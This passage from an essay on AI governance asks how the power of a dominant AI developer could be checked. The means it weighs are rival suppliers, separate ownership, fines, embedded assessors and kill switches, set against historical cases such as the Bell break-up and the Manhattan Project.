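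A single buyer can therefore keep two suppliers in business, but these two did not depend on it entirely. GE also sold engines to airlines, so it could lose the original F-15 contract and return a decade later. An AI company whose only customer was a state project might not survive losing one contract. The F-35 dispute also shows the value of dividing control over money. Congress kept the second engine funded for about four years after the Pentagon wanted to end it, although the program was eventually cancelled.

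### When a rival becomes external

These arrangements can be compared by what a unit could do if the owner refused to support its idea. A team protected only by published rules could appeal to headquarters. One with its own board could continue until its budget ran out. A unit whose outside shareholders held most of the votes could raise money and launch the product, provided it had chips, staff and a way to reach customers. If it rented all its chips from the dominant developer, it would be legally independent but still rely on the developer to operate. A licensee could sell a rival product but could not replace the base model. A fully separate company could raise money, launch the product and replace the base model, but it would be an external rival.

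Separation gives up two advantages of a single owner, pooled chips and coordinated pauses. Hadshar and Davidson suggest keeping some shared restraint by requiring developers to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. It is less certain that separation would weaken security, because a single project might attract earlier and more serious attacks, and governments could help every company defend itself. Later mergers can also reverse a separation. The Bell break-up created seven regional companies, and by 2006 mergers had reduced them to three.

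### Whether the law could hold a developer to its promises

A legal penalty makes it more expensive to break a promise. In the earlier example, where a headquarters promised to fund its team's proposals, a dominant developer would keep its word only if doing so cost less than $4 million. A fine raises that limit by the amount of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the developer expected a team's project to lose $500 million and saw a 10% chance of having to pay, the fine would have to be about $5 billion to protect the team, an amount that a developer making $40 billion a year could afford.

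Courts and regulators may also be too slow. About ten years passed between the government's lawsuit and the Bell break-up, and an AI developer might replace its models dozens of times in that period. Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to fall behind if AI advances very quickly, and compares the problem to running a military campaign by issuing regulations. His remedies include government representatives inside the company and a board that monitors it continuously. Embedded assessors could also help if a law guaranteed their access. But officials who work that closely with a developer may come to share its view of which projects deserve support.

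A government that relied on the developer's AI for its defence might hesitate to punish the developer. The developer could also use its AI to find weaknesses in the law and lobby for changes. Regulators could use AI too, but if the only comparable models belonged to the developer they were investigating, they would need a guaranteed right to use them.

A state project raises a further difficulty because the government would have to enforce the rules against itself. Legislators and judges can do that only if they know what the project is doing. Bostrom points out that only a few congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt died.

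The law would probably work best if it divided ownership before any developer became dominant. A judge who must enforce a rule about computing time has to discover each breach, understand it and order a remedy, perhaps every few weeks. If a rival already owns its chips and has its own copy of a model, the judge only has to stop the developer from taking them away. Kill switches don't require a judge, but they restrain a developer only until it can build data centres that lack them.
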